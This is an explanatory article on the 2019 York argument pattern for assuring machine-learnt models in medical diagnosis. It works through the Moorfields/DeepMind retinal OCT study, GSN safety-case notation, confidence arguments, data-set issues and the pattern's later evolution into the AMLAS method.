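# The 2019 argument pattern by Picardi, Hawkins, Paterson and Habli for assuring machine learning in medical diagnosis

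## How a study of retinal scans was turned into an explicit argument

In 2019 Chiara Picardi, Richard Hawkins, Colin Paterson and Ibrahim Habli of the University of York published a reusable argument for justifying the use of machine learning in medical diagnosis and presented it at SAFECOMP, a computer safety conference. A machine-learnt model is software whose behaviour comes from training on examples instead of rules written by a programmer. By 2019 several such models had matched or beaten doctors in published tests. They argued that such results are not enough to justify using a model in a clinic, and that whoever wants to deploy it must also show that the tests, the data and the standard of comparison suit that clinic. Their template sets out what this further argument must contain, with blanks for the details of a particular system. They suggested that it might also apply to other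 critical fields where machine learning informs decisions.

Picardi and colleagues at York started from a prominent study of eye scans. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) reported a system that advises how urgently a patient should see a retina specialist. Its error rate was about as low as that of the best experts recruited for the study. The York team wrote out, claim by claim, the argument that such a result implies, and then asked what an independent assessor would still need to know.

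### Assurance cases and their notation

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system will work as intended for a stated use in a stated environment. If its main claim is that the system is acceptably safe, engineers call it a safety case. Many industries already require one before a system can be approved.

Picardi, Hawkins, Paterson and Habli, who were at York, drew their argument in the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which lays out an assurance case as linked boxes. Researchers at York devised GSN in the early 1990s, and the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) sets out its rules.

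Suppose a manufacturer has to justify a control system. The rectangle at the top of the diagram states the main claim, which GSN calls a goal, that the control system is acceptably safe. Arrows with solid heads, meaning "supported by", run from it to two further goals. One is that the makers have eliminated or sufficiently reduced every hazard they identified, and the other is that they developed the software with suitable rigour. Each of these needs support in turn, until the chain ends in solutions, drawn as circles, which refer to evidence. For one hazard, the evidence might be a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures could combine to cause it. Arrows with hollow heads mean "in context of". One links the top goal to a context box describing where and how the system will operate, because a safety claim means little without those conditions.

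The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group stresses that a finished GSN diagram only records what its author asserts, and that the reader must judge whether the support is adequate. Context is especially easy to leave unexamined. A context box limits the scope of its goal and of everything beneath that goal, but the core notation doesn't let an author attach support to it, because a "supported by" arrow can start only from a goal or from a strategy (a box that explains a step of reasoning). An author can therefore write "test data: 997 patients" in a context box without saying why those are the right patients.

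### The retinal system

The scans come from optical coherence tomography (OCT), which resembles three-dimensional ultrasound but measures reflected near-infrared light instead of sound. It resolves living tissue to about five thousandths of a millimetre. Moorfields Eye Hospital in London developed the machine learning system with the company DeepMind. Clinicians at Moorfields use OCT to triage patients with problems in the macula, the central part of the retina, into four groups: urgent referral, semi-urgent referral, routine referral or observation only.

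The system reaches its advice in two stages. First, a segmentation neural network assigns every point in the raw scan to one of 15 classes, which include healthy tissues, signs of disease such as fluid inside the retina, and artefacts such as those caused by blinking. The result is a tissue map. A classification network then receives only this map and returns a referral suggestion and probabilities for ten diagnostic labels. De Fauw and colleagues trained five copies of each network from different random starting points. The five segmentation networks produce five maps of each scan, each classification network processes all five maps, and the system averages the 25 results.

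They split the work this way to separate variation in how scanners render the same tissue from variation in how patients show the same disease. Only the first network has to handle the variation between scanners.

To train the segmentation network, ophthalmologists outlined tissues by hand in 877 scans, on roughly three of the 128 slices in each. The developers trained the classification network on maps that the segmentation network had produced from 14,884 scans of 7,621 patients. They then tested the whole system on 997 other patients. The gold standard was each patient's full clinical record, including what doctors found out after the first visit.

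Eight Moorfields experts, four retina specialists and four optometrists, judged the same 997 cases. The system, using only the scan, gave the wrong referral for 55 patients, an error rate of 5.5 per cent, but never assigned a patient in urgent need to observation only. The two best specialists had error rates of 6.7 and 6.8 per cent, not significantly different from the system's, and the other six experts did significantly worse. In a second session, the experts also had a photograph of the back of the eye and summary notes, which the system never received. Their results improved, with five performing about as well as the system and three still doing significantly worse.

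The developers also tested the system on scans from another manufacturer's machine, and it got 46.6 per cent of referrals wrong. They labelled 152 scans from the new machine by hand and retrained the segmentation network on the old and new scans together, leaving the classification network unchanged. Errors fell to 4 in 116, or 3.4 per cent. The initial failure is probably the study's best support for the York authors' position, because a hospital that owned the second scanner could have read the results from the first 997 patients carefully and found no warning of it.

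### The argument behind the results

*Perspectives on Assurance Case Development for Retinal Disease Diagnosis using Deep Learning* (Picardi and Habli, 2019) was the first attempt to set out this study as an assurance case. It uses only evidence that the original researchers had published, limits its claims to the Moorfields referral pathway, and presents two argument fragments, one for each network.

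The fragment for the classification network is the simpler of the two. Its top goal is that the network matches or exceeds expert performance when given tissue maps. Two goals support this, one comparing the network with experts who saw only the scans and the other with experts who also had the extra clinical information. The referral results are the evidence for both. Context boxes give the network's design, the 14,884 training scans, the 993 validation scans the developers used to tune it, the 997 test patients, the gold standard, and each expert's years of experience.

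The top goal for the segmentation network is that it creates detailed tissue maps that a human can interpret. According to the argument, the map agrees with a hand-drawn one when the scan is clear. When the scan is ambiguous, the five copies of the network offer different but plausible readings, much as human experts would, and videos of these readings serve as evidence. Another goal concerns performance on two makes of scanner. Picardi and Habli also included a goal that clinicians can readily view the map, and marked it with a small diamond, the GSN symbol for an unfinished argument. They had found no evidence of how far clinicians accept the display or how well it works for them. A doctor can inspect the map but not how the system gets from the map to the referral, so the final decision is not transparent.

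Laid side by side, the fragments have the same shape, which the two authors drew as a preliminary pattern. A performance claim sits at the top and performance evidence sits beneath it. Everything else is context: the technology, the clinical setting, the benchmark, and the training, validation and test data. The four-author SAFECOMP paper starts from this same implicit argument, with one claim about performance, one body of evidence, and a ring of context that nobody defends. (Its pattern marks those undefended places as assurance claim points, where a separate argument has to give grounds for confidence.)

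Picardi and Habli acknowledged that their case does not directly address patient safety. They left open whether matching human experts is an acceptable basis for a safety claim, how to treat human and organisational factors that are hard to measure, and whether regulators have the skills to challenge this kind of evidence.

### Checking the figures

Because the argument is explicit, it is easier to check against the original study, and one piece of evidence does not match. Picardi and Habli cite scores of 99.21 per cent for the first scanner and 99.93 per cent for the second as evidence for the segmentation network, and the SAFECOMP paper keeps them under that network. The scores are areas under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which here means the chance that the system ranks a randomly chosen urgent case above a randomly chosen non-urgent one. De Fauw and colleagues report them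 as test performance on urgent referral, which is an output of the whole system, so they measure both networks together.

The classification results are indirect evidence about the segmentation network, because the classification network could hardly do so well on a second scanner if the retrained segmentation network were giving it poor maps. But they do not measure how closely the maps match the tissue. De Fauw and colleagues show example maps beside hand-drawn ones, without a score for agreement.

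The data sets need similar care. The table compares each set's stated use in the original study with its place in the segmentation argument.

| Scans | Scanner | Use according to De Fauw and colleagues | Place in the segmentation argument of Picardi and Habli |
|---|---|---|---|
| 877 | First | Training the segmentation network | Training |
| 224 | First | Validating the segmentation network | Validation |
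| 997 | First | Testing referrals by the whole system | Test |
| 152 | Second | Training the segmentation network | Training |
| 112 | Second | Validation, though for which network is unclear | Validation |
| 116 | Second | Testing referrals by the whole system | Test |

So data from the 997 and 116 patients were not used to test segmentation. Part of the confusion comes from the original study. Its list of data sets gives the 224 scans as a validation set, and according to its methods section, the developers chose the network's settings by performance on those scans. But its picture captions call the same scans the segmentation test set. Similarly, the list describes the 112 scans as validation data for classification, but the methods section includes them among the scans that ophthalmologists segmented by hand.

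This does not affect the referral results, but strictly speaking it leaves the segmentation network without a test set of its own. The claim that the network's maps agree with hand-drawn ones rests on examples from scans the developers had used for tuning. Selviandro, Hawkins and Habli later redrew the retinal argument in a different notation in *A Visual Notation for the Representation of Assurance Cases using SACM*, placing it beneath a single claim about how well the system provides correct diagnoses and referrals. A score for urgent referral fits more naturally at that level.

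### What an assessor would still ask

To look for gaps in the implicit argument, the York authors followed a review procedure that Tim Kelly published in 2007 and that the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group includes in its guidance. A reviewer first identifies the claims and the evidence, then looks for structural errors such as circular reasoning, then checks whether the author has explained enough for others to follow the argument. The reviewer challenges the argument only after these steps, asking, for example, whether the evidence is relevant, whether it covers the whole claim, and whether a small change in it would overturn the conclusion.

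Picardi and colleagues also reviewed published systems for treating sepsis and for detecting irregular heart rhythms, but show only the retinal case. They drew six considerations from their review: the clinical setting, the benchmark, the choice of model, the training and validation data, the test data and the development process. They do not present these as faults in the retinal study. De Fauw and colleagues were reporting research, and named a randomised controlled trial as a next step.

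The study's clinical setting, for example, was 32 Moorfields sites serving a mixed urban population in and around London. An assessor would ask whether a hospital elsewhere, or a high-street optometrist, would see the same patients, own the same scanners and refer by the same rules. The developers also excluded conditions with fewer than ten cases. They excluded scans too poor to read as well, reasoning that staff would normally retake them. An assessor would want to know what happens in a clinic that does not.

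Another concern is whether eight experts from one hospital are the right benchmark and whether matching them is enough. Their experience ranged from two and a half years to 21, and they agreed on only 63.5 per cent of cases even with all the clinical information. The comparison also depends on which session is used. Experts in a real clinic would have the notes and the photograph, and most of them performed about as well as the system when they had both.

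De Fauw and colleagues also trained a single network to go straight from the raw scan to a referral. Its error rate was 5.5 per cent, the same as the two-stage model's, so accuracy is not a reason to prefer two networks. The case for two stages depends on easier transfer to a new scanner and on a map that clinicians can inspect. The retraining experiment is decent evidence for easier transfer, but Picardi and Habli could find no support for the map's value to clinicians.

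An assessor would ask whether the examples in the training and validation data are correct and represent future patients. The labels for the 14,884 training scans came from an automated search of notes and a review of the scans by trained staff, which is less thorough than the full review of records behind the test labels. Patients who needed only observation supplied 9 per cent of the training scans but 25 per cent of the test scans. The study lists 7,621 patients for training and 927 for validation, which makes 8,548, but it gives 7,981 for the two sets together. Either the lists count some patients twice, perhaps because their scans fell into different referral groups, or some patients had scans in both sets. The second possibility would make the validation results look somewhat better than they should, but it would not affect the results for the 997 test patients, whom the developers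 selected separately.

Those 997 exceed the 553 that the developers calculated they needed. The assessor would ask whether the test data cover the variety of cases that a clinic will meet. They come from the same hospital and the same years as the training data, and they include only 31 partial-thickness macular holes. The test data for the second scanner cover 116 patients, 34 of them urgent, so the apparent improvement from 5.5 to 3.4 per cent could easily be chance.

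The development process is the hardest of the six to judge from a published paper. De Fauw and colleagues describe the design of the networks, the 160,000 training steps and the data they used to choose each setting. They could not release the code because it relies on proprietary components. An assessor would want records showing who built the system, what tools they used and how their work was checked. A mistake in handling the data, such as letting test cases influence the tuning, can raise a test score without making the model better for patients.

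## What the pattern claims about performance, the model, the data and the tests

The York authors rebuilt the implicit argument as a template whose core is one claim, the evidence for it and five context boxes. They added an assurance claim point on the link to each box.

### The claim, its evidence and its context

The top claim is that a model reaches a required level of performance on a property in an operating environment, with those four terms left blank to be filled in. For the retinal system, the completed claim might be that it suggests the correct referral for at least 93 per cent of new patients at Moorfields.

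The pattern's blanks take some thought to fill in. For the property, De Fauw and colleagues mostly counted wrong referrals, but they also gave penalty points to each kind of mistake. For a patient in urgent need, the points roughly match the weeks of delay before treatment, up to 100 if the system advises only observation. The developers adjusted the system's output in two ways, one to balance accuracy against penalty points and the other to minimise penalty points alone. The same trained networks can therefore give different advice on the same scan, so whoever writes the case has to specify which version the claim covers.

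The required performance level needs to be set with similar care. The 997 test patients included 252 in urgent need, and the system did not advise observation alone for any of them. But a system that made this mistake for 1.2 per cent of urgent patients would still have about a one in 20 chance of making none in 252 cases. A hospital would need much more evidence to show that the rate was below one in a thousand.

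The performance evidence supports the claim without intermediate steps. The five context boxes describe the operating environment, the benchmark (the standard for judging whether performance is acceptable), the machine-learnt model, the development data and the test data. Their links have claim points labelled ACP1 to ACP5, and an author attaches a separate argument, called a confidence argument, at each one.

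ACP1 and ACP2 concern the operating environment and the benchmark. The York authors leave both to the wider assurance case for the whole diagnosis system. This is reasonable, because the people who build a model can't determine on their own who will refer patients, what a doctor will do with the advice or how much harm a missed case would cause. But until somebody writes the wider case, the required level of performance is unjustified, even if the model meets it.

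### Why the confidence arguments stand apart

Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues introduced claim points in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (2011). They had noticed that safety cases mixed reasons why a system was safe with reasons for believing the evidence. Writers tended to include anything that might bear on safety, so the arguments grew long and their weaknesses were hard to spot. Hawkins and colleagues proposed limiting the main argument to claims about the system and its hazards, and putting the reasons for believing it in a linked confidence argument.

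Their example is an imaginary insulin pump. The main argument is that the makers have dealt adequately with each hazard, such as an insulin overdose. One of its context boxes refers to the pump's design document, which could mislead a reader if the word processor had corrupted it or a patient had altered the pump. The confidence argument deals with both possibilities. Nobody has reported such faults in the word processor, and testing the finished pump would probably expose an error in the document anyway. These points are useful, but they would distract readers if they were included in the argument about overdoses.

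Whoever writes a confidence argument has to show that each item of context or evidence is trustworthy, meaning free from flaws, and appropriate for its use in the main argument. They give grounds for believing this, then list the assurance deficits, the gaps in knowledge that prevent complete confidence. A deficit is acceptable if contrary evidence is unlikely to exist or if the rest of the case doesn't depend much on the point.

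The separation has drawbacks, some of which Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge. Writing a confidence argument for every assertion in a large case may be impractical, so authors have to choose the most important ones. Confidence in each part also does not guarantee confidence in the whole, because several parts can share a flaw. In the retinal study, the development data and the test data both come from Moorfields records made between June 2012 and January 2017. A systematic error in how the hospital recorded diagnoses could undermine both ACP4 and ACP5, and an author who worked through the claim points one at a time could easily miss it.

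*A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) complains that claim points can lead to complicated confidence cases. It prefers numerical estimates of confidence, which it acknowledges are controversial. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) makes a more basic objection, that a special confidence argument is unnecessary because confidence in the conclusion follows once an author has justified every premise and every inference. That seems logically right, but GSN doesn't let an author attach support to a context box, so the justification for the test data has to go somewhere else. An author could turn all five boxes into ordinary claims, which would provide the same justification in a larger main diagram, so for a pattern this small the disagreement is mostly about layout.

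There is little evidence on whether the benefits outweigh the work. Hawkins and colleagues report that in their early experience the main arguments became clearer and shorter, but they give no measurements. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 practitioners, of whom only three had used confidence arguments. Thirteen named extra work as a barrier, though they were discussing confidence assessment methods in general.

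### The model

At ACP3 the developer has to defend the model itself, and the pattern divides this into two claims.

One claim is that the development strategy was appropriate. This covers the type of model, the hyperparameters (settings that the developers choose and training does not adjust, such as how strongly the network responds to each error) and the validation strategy, which is how the developers compared candidate versions on data kept out of training. De Fauw and colleagues provide much of this information. For example, they omitted dropout and weight decay, two common ways to stop a network from memorising its training examples, from the segmentation network because preliminary experiments had shown no improvement. However, they report those experiments in one sentence, without figures.

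Their choice of five copies of each network shows why an assessor would want the full record. They published error rates for different numbers of copies, and going from four to five made almost no difference. But they measured those rates on the 997 test patients, so if they had used these results to choose five, they would have tuned the system on its own test set. They explain that they took the number from earlier research instead, but a reader who saw only the error rates could not have known that.

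The other claim is that the model has the features its use requires, such as explainability or robustness. A model is explainable to the extent that people can understand why it produced a result, and robust to the extent that it performs well despite variations in its input that should not matter. A model can have a good average score without being either. The tissue map makes the retinal system partly explainable, though the step from map to referral is still opaque. On robustness, the five segmentation networks produced very different maps when first given scans from an unfamiliar machine. De Fauw and colleagues suggest that software could use such disagreement for automatic quality control. They didn't test how reliably it would catch bad scans, so for this claim it is only a promising idea.

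### The data

ACP4 covers the development data and ACP5 the test data. The pattern uses the same argument for both, with one sub-claim that the requirements for the data are right and another that the data meet them. It makes sense to separate these because a data set can fully meet a poor requirement. For example, a hospital archive can meet the requirement "scans of adults with symptoms of macular disease" and still be wrong for a clinic that also screens people without symptoms.

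Data are relevant if they resemble the data the model will receive in use, and complete if they cover the range of those data, including different scanners, ages and diseases. In the retinal study, the mean age was 69.5 among the patients whose scans the developers used for training and validation, 63.1 among the 997 test patients and 58.2 among the 116 patients in the test of the second scanner. These differences may be harmless, but if there had been a written requirement about age, somebody would have had to explain why.

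Even a large sample may contain only a few cases of a rare disease. The developers can look for more examples or exclude the disease, as De Fauw and colleagues did for conditions with fewer than ten cases. Under the pattern, the description of the operating environment should also state this exclusion, since the results don't cover those patients. The exclusion is hard to apply in practice because a clinic can't turn away patients with a rare disease before anyone has diagnosed it.

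Experts also disagree about what some scans show, so the developer has to explain how disputed cases got their labels. Three junior ophthalmologists each graded all 993 validation scans, and a senior specialist settled their disagreements. For the test patients, junior and senior graders also reviewed the full notes. However, the researchers left out any scan they could not assign a diagnosis. Such scans may well be harder than average, and if so, the published error rate is somewhat lower than a clinic would see.

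Test data must also be independent of development. At a minimum, no test patient should appear in the training data. For stronger independence, a separate team can collect the test data, so that the developers' assumptions don't shape both sets, or the scans can come from another hospital, where staff, equipment and patients differ. The retinal study meets the minimum, and the people who graded the test scans were not the experts whose performance the researchers compared with the system's. But all the scans came from Moorfields. According to the study's list of contributions, seven of its authors created the data set and defined the labels, and one of them also worked on the software. This isn't improper, but it is a weaker form of independence than the York authors describe.

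### Two weak points in the pattern

The pattern has no claim point on the performance evidence. This is odd, because Hawkins helped to write both the pattern and the 2011 paper, in which the link from a claim to its evidence is one of the places that need a claim point. Hawkins and colleagues point out that testing can mislead even if the test cases are fine, because the testers may run the wrong version of the system, depart from the procedure or judge the answers by a faulty standard, and someone may corrupt the results before analysis. ACP5 therefore seems not to fill the gap, although good test data are a large part of a good test.

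The retinal case is an actual example, because it uses scores for the whole system to support a claim about the segmentation network alone. A confidence argument about appropriateness should catch this mismatch, even though nothing is wrong with the scores or the test patients themselves. In 2020 Picardi, Paterson and colleagues added the missing claim point in *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*.

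The wording of the data claim is also a problem. The York authors claim that both data sets are sufficient to create the model, but test data that had helped to create the model would no longer be fit to test it. The obvious fix is to say that test data must be sufficient to judge the model.

The wording matters because training and testing need different data. When De Fauw and colleagues retrained the segmentation network for the second scanner, they showed it 2.5 examples from the new machine for every one from the old, although they had far fewer scans from the new machine. This is a sensible way to train a network on unfamiliar images, but a test set with the same proportions would give a misleading overall error rate for any hospital with a different mix of scanners. An author who reused ACP4's data requirements at ACP5 could make this mistake while following the pattern exactly.

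### Moving the system to a second hospital

Suppose that a rural hospital far from London wants to use the retinal system for patients referred by local opticians. The hospital uses the same four referral groups as Moorfields, but its only scanner is a Zeiss Cirrus, which was not one of the two makes used in the main study. It requires the system to suggest the correct referral for at least 93 per cent of these patients, because the two best Moorfields specialists achieved about that from the scans alone.

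De Fauw and colleagues did test some Cirrus scans in a small feasibility study at Moorfields, where the original system got 16.4 per cent of 61 referrals wrong. After they retrained the segmentation network with six hand-labelled Cirrus scans, the error rate fell to 9.8 per cent, which is still above the rural hospital's target of 7 per cent. If that figure represents six errors in 61, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 4 and 20 per cent. The researchers don't say whether the six training scans were among the 61. If they were, the improvement looks better than it should.

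The table shows how much of the pattern the hospital could fill from the published study.

| Part of the pattern | Available from the published study | State of the blank |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Two-stage design, with a trial version for Cirrus scans | Partly filled: the hospital must specify the exact retrained version |
| Property | Correct referral into one of four groups | Filled |
| Required performance | Results of the Moorfields experts | Filled by the hospital's own choice of 93 per cent |
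| Operating environment (ACP1 or ACP2) | A description of Moorfields | Empty |
| Benchmark (ACP1 or ACP2) | Comparison with Moorfields experts | Named, but with no argument that it suits this hospital |
| Performance evidence | 61 Cirrus scans from Moorfields | Nearly empty, and short of the target |
| Confidence in the model (ACP3) | Design, settings and validation of the main versions | Partly filled: little about the Cirrus version or the features this hospital needs |
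| Confidence in the development data (ACP4) | Sources, labels and exclusions at Moorfields | Partly filled: six Cirrus training scans and no local patients |
| Confidence in the test data (ACP5) | Two Moorfields test sets from other scanners | Empty |

The hospital's 93 per cent benchmark may be too low, because it comes from specialists who saw only scans. In the test of the second scanner, five specialists who also had the clinical notes each made between two and four errors on 116 patients (1.7 to 3.4 per cent). If doctors at the rural hospital normally read the notes, a 7 per cent error rate could be worse for patients than current practice, even though it matches a published expert score.

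The rural hospital cannot fully address ACP4 by itself. The Moorfields data are not public, and examining even part of them may require Moorfields' permission and ethical approval. Without access, the rural hospital would have to rely on the published description to decide whether the training patients resemble its own. Picardi and Habli found no evidence in the study that the results generalise beyond Moorfields.

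The hospital could address ACP5 more fully by building a test set from its own archive. The correct referral often becomes clear only after later visits, so the hospital would need old scans from patients whose outcomes it now knows. De Fauw and colleagues set a minimum of 553 patients for their test, which was enough to estimate how often the system catches the cases it should, and how often it raises false alarms, to within five percentage points. A hospital that wanted similar precision would need roughly as many patients, all scanned on the Cirrus and none used in the retraining.

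## How the pattern was revised into the AMLAS method

With the 2019 pattern, the rural hospital could see which arguments it still had to make, but it would find little guidance on how to write them or what work would produce the evidence. To address this, the York researchers revised the pattern in 2020 and, in 2021, published AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a six-stage method for building a safety case for a machine-learning component.

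### The 2020 revision

Picardi and colleagues presented the revision at SafeAI, a workshop on AI safety. They called the 2019 pattern "initial" and acknowledged that its discussion of confidence arguments was brief.

The biggest change is to the top claim. In 2019 it was that the model reaches a required level of performance. In 2020 it became that the model satisfies its ML safety requirements, which follow from the hazards of the whole system. A version of the retinal system that suggested the correct referral for 93 per cent of patients would meet the rural hospital's target even if many of its mistakes were to assign urgent patients to observation only. A safety requirement could limit that mistake directly, for instance to one urgent patient in a thousand. Picardi and colleagues give a similar example from driving. Mistaking an adult for a child is better than mistaking an adult for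 a tree, so developers should penalise the second mistake more heavily when they train and score the model.

The safety requirements also replace the benchmark in the revised pattern. A developer can no longer just name "expert performance" as the standard, because someone has to work out from the hazards how well the model must perform. But Picardi and colleagues describe how to generate these requirements as an open challenge, so a hospital that adopted the revised pattern would still have had to find its own method.

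They gave the new claim point on the evidence the label ACP6, and drew the wider argument that the earlier paper had left to others. That argument includes the claim about the model alongside three others, about integrating the model into the system, monitoring it in use and managing updates.

For the confidence arguments themselves, they supplied a general pattern. The author names an item, such as a data set or the model, and lists the properties it should have. For each property, the author then describes the activities that ensure it and gives evidence from them. The lists come from *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, a 2019 survey by Rob Ashmore, Radu Calinescu and Colin Paterson. Data should be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. A model should perform well, be robust and be interpretable. (The survey also lists reusability, which matters less for safety.)

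In one example, a component must identify conditions from scans made in UK hospitals, which are supposed to use four models of MRI machine. To make the data complete, the developers must gather scans from all four, and the evidence is that the training set contains them. A requirement like this would have exposed the retinal system's weakness before anyone tried the second scanner. But as written, one scan from each model of machine would satisfy the requirement, and meeting it doesn't show that the component works on any of them.

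Another of their examples is stricter because, unlike the MRI example, it sets a threshold that a component can fail to meet. A vision component must stay at least 98 per cent accurate when the camera lens has a scratch of up to one millimetre. The developers add artificial scratches to the training images, then test the component on pictures taken through lenses they have scratched in a laboratory.

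The general pattern has two claim points of its own, which Picardi and colleagues don't explain. Presumably the author should also justify the choice of properties and activities, but it isn't clear how far that justification should go.

### Data hidden from the developers

The revision also introduced a third data set, for verification. Developers usually test a model, change it based on the results and test it again, and after enough rounds they have tuned it to the test data. Picardi and colleagues therefore proposed that a separate assurance team collect the verification data and withhold them until the developers have a final model. This team should deliberately look for difficult and rare cases.

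Keeping test data secret and including hard cases are both useful, but a test set weighted towards hard cases can't show how well the model performs on ordinary patients. The assurance team would need to report results for a representative sample separately.

The 2020 diagram has context boxes for the development data and test data but none for the verification data, so it doesn't show where to justify the verification data.

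### The six stages of AMLAS

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) expanded the single diagram into a set of linked patterns, at least one for each stage of the work. Picardi, Hawkins, Paterson and Habli wrote it with Calinescu and Yan Jia. For each stage, the guidance lists the activities to carry out and the documents they should produce, and the stage ends when the team fills in its pattern. Claims are numbered by stage, so G2.2 belongs to the pattern for stage 2. After a failure at one stage, the team may have to return to an earlier one.

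**Stage 1, scoping,** starts from the hazards of the whole system. Safety engineers and developers decide which safety requirements fall to the machine-learning component, taking account of its surroundings. For cancer screening, they need to know the clinical pathway and how closely an independent clinician checks the output. The requirements aren't yet written in machine-learning terms. For example, a car's component might have to identify pedestrians on or near a crossing from 50 metres away. The argument depends on the wider safety process having allocated these requirements correctly, so a poor hazard analysis would undermine the rest of it.

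In **Stage 2, safety requirements,** the team translates them into requirements a developer can measure. For the pedestrian, the model might have to draw a box no more than 10 per cent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole person. Claim G2.3 is that the translation is valid, and the evidence comes from expert review or simulation. Claim G2.2 is that the model meets the translated requirements, which must always cover robustness as well as performance. The team lists the ways inputs may vary in use, such as differences between patients or limitations of the sensors, and sets requirements for them. In the retinal case, the list would obviously include the make of scanner.

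**Stage 3, data management,** covers the development data, the internal test data that developers use between versions, and the hidden verification data. The team specifies what the data must contain, explains why that is enough, and checks each set. Hawkins and colleagues mention a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure. Men supplied 93.6 per cent of its training data, although doctors would use it for both sexes. Labelling rules can also change a model's published score considerably. Hawkins and colleagues cite work by Krause and colleagues in which the same model made 30 per cent fewer errors when three retina specialists settled the labels by adjudication instead of majority vote.

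Completeness is hard to achieve even for a simple task. In one of the AMLAS examples, a system has to recognise 43 types of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and at eight levels of obstruction. That makes 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations. Under the guidance, the team must look systematically for missing combinations and justify the gaps, but it doesn't need an example of every combination.

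In **Stage 4, model learning,** developers create candidate models and choose among them. They keep a log of their decisions, their reasons and the software tools they used. Such a log would give an assessor the records that could not be obtained from the published retinal study.

**Stage 5, verification,** requires at least one independent check of every safety requirement, using a test on the hidden data, a formal proof or both. A proof covers every input in a defined range, but that range may have little practical relevance. Hawkins and colleagues point out that a guarantee against small changes in pixel values does little to show whether a network will work in rain. The degree of independence should depend on how critical the model is, and may extend to data from other hospitals or a separate organisation.

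**Stage 6, deployment,** covers the model as part of a working system. The team predicts what errors the model may make, designs the system to tolerate them, and tests the whole system in realistic scenarios. For a retinal system, these scenarios could follow the clinical pathways. The guidance also suggests a six-month hospital trial in which clinicians see the system's advice but make the diagnoses themselves.

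In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) reorganised this last stage around a log of deployment assumptions. The log records the expected hardware, software libraries and inputs, which the team must check at installation and monitor afterwards, because a model can change between the laboratory and the clinic. For example, a network compressed to run on a smaller device may lose accuracy, so developers need to repeat the verification on that device. At the rural hospital, a new scanner would violate an assumption in the log even if the model stayed the same.

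### Where each part of the 2019 pattern went

The table follows each element of the 2019 pattern through both revisions.

| 2019 pattern | 2020 revision | AMLAS, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim of required performance | Claim that the model meets its ML safety requirements | Stage 2 (G2.2, with performance under G2.4), verified in stage 5 |
| Performance evidence, with no claim point | Verification evidence, with ACP6 | Stage 5, with claims about independence and the test platform |
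| Operating environment | Context with a claim point | Stage 1, as a description without a claim point |
| Benchmark | ML safety requirements | Stage 1 as a possible source of risk criteria, and stage 2 as measurable requirements |
| Model: development strategy | Activities in the confidence argument at ACP3 | Stage 4 (G4.3) |
| Model: required features | Robustness and interpretability at ACP3 | Stage 2, with robustness compulsory (G2.5) and interpretability where it affects safety |
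| Development data | ACP4 | Stage 3 |
| Test data | ACP5, plus hidden verification data | Stage 3, for use in stages 4 and 5 |

The claim points for data and the model are the parts of the 2019 pattern that survive most clearly in AMLAS. They are attached at G2.2, where one leads to the data argument from stage 3 and the other to the model argument from stage 4. The context there includes all three data sets, so the diagram now includes the verification data.

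The data argument also keeps its 2019 structure. G3.2 is the claim that the data requirements are sufficient, and G3.3 is the claim that the data meet them. The general pattern of 2020 did not separate these claims and instead went through the desired properties one at a time. AMLAS combines the two structures, with the argument under G3.3 organized by property.

The model argument changed in a similar way. The 2020 example for ACP3 divided it by property into branches for performance, robustness and interpretability. In AMLAS, the claims about the development approach cover the type of model, its parameters and the process that produced it. These claims are much closer to the "development strategy" claim of 2019.

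In the 2019 pattern, a claim point on the description of the operating environment showed that the description had to be justified. In AMLAS the description is plain context again. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that it may need a confidence argument, but leave this argument out of the diagram to keep the diagram clear. That is reasonable for people who know the method, but someone who only fills in the boxes could miss the need for the argument, which is the kind of omission the 2019 pattern was meant to prevent.

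The benchmark is now only one of several sources for risk criteria, which can come from an existing system, standards or the views of experts and users. Hawkins and colleagues still use the retinal study to illustrate a comparison with people. By their count, the system classed an urgent case as routine 13 times, while one specialist did so 20 times. They caution that there may be no single human standard, because performance varies so much between people.

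The 2019 problem with the wording of the data claim also remains, because G3.2 is still about creating a model but also covers the verification data. G3.3 is confusing too, because it requires all three sets to meet the data requirements, including balance, even though the verification set should concentrate on difficult cases. Paterson and colleagues state that verification data need not be balanced or complete, but their data pattern still puts all three sets under the same claims. Their verification pattern has a separate claim that the test data are good enough to check the requirement in question, and an author would do better to defend the hidden data there.

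### Interpretability as a separate argument

The 2019 claim about required features included little detail on how to show that a model is explainable. Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, developed this part into a separate pattern for safety-critical systems.

Ward's *Interpretability requirements*, separate guidance for York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme, explains why a general claim of explainability is too vague. An author has to specify what needs explaining, when and to whom. Developers mostly need to understand the logic of the whole model so that they can predict and correct its failures. A doctor needs the reason for a particular result, and an accident investigator needs to reconstruct a decision. The retinal tissue map might serve the doctor reasonably well but be of little use to a developer who wants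 to know why the classification network fails on a rare disease.

The AMLAS guidance includes a test in which the team shows users the map without the diagnosis and checks whether they can interpret it. Such a test would supply some of the evidence on clinical use that Picardi and Habli could not find in the original study. Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2022) concluded in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* that explainability methods are valuable in a safety case but not sufficient by themselves.

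### Is the 2019 pattern a precursor of AMLAS?

The citations only partly support the word "precursor". Picardi and colleagues state that they refined the 2019 pattern, and the 2021 guidance cites their 2020 paper but not the 2019 one. The 2025 article's 91 references include neither the 2019 pattern nor its 2020 revision. The article describes the AMLAS patterns as new and names the survey by Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson as the initial basis of the method.

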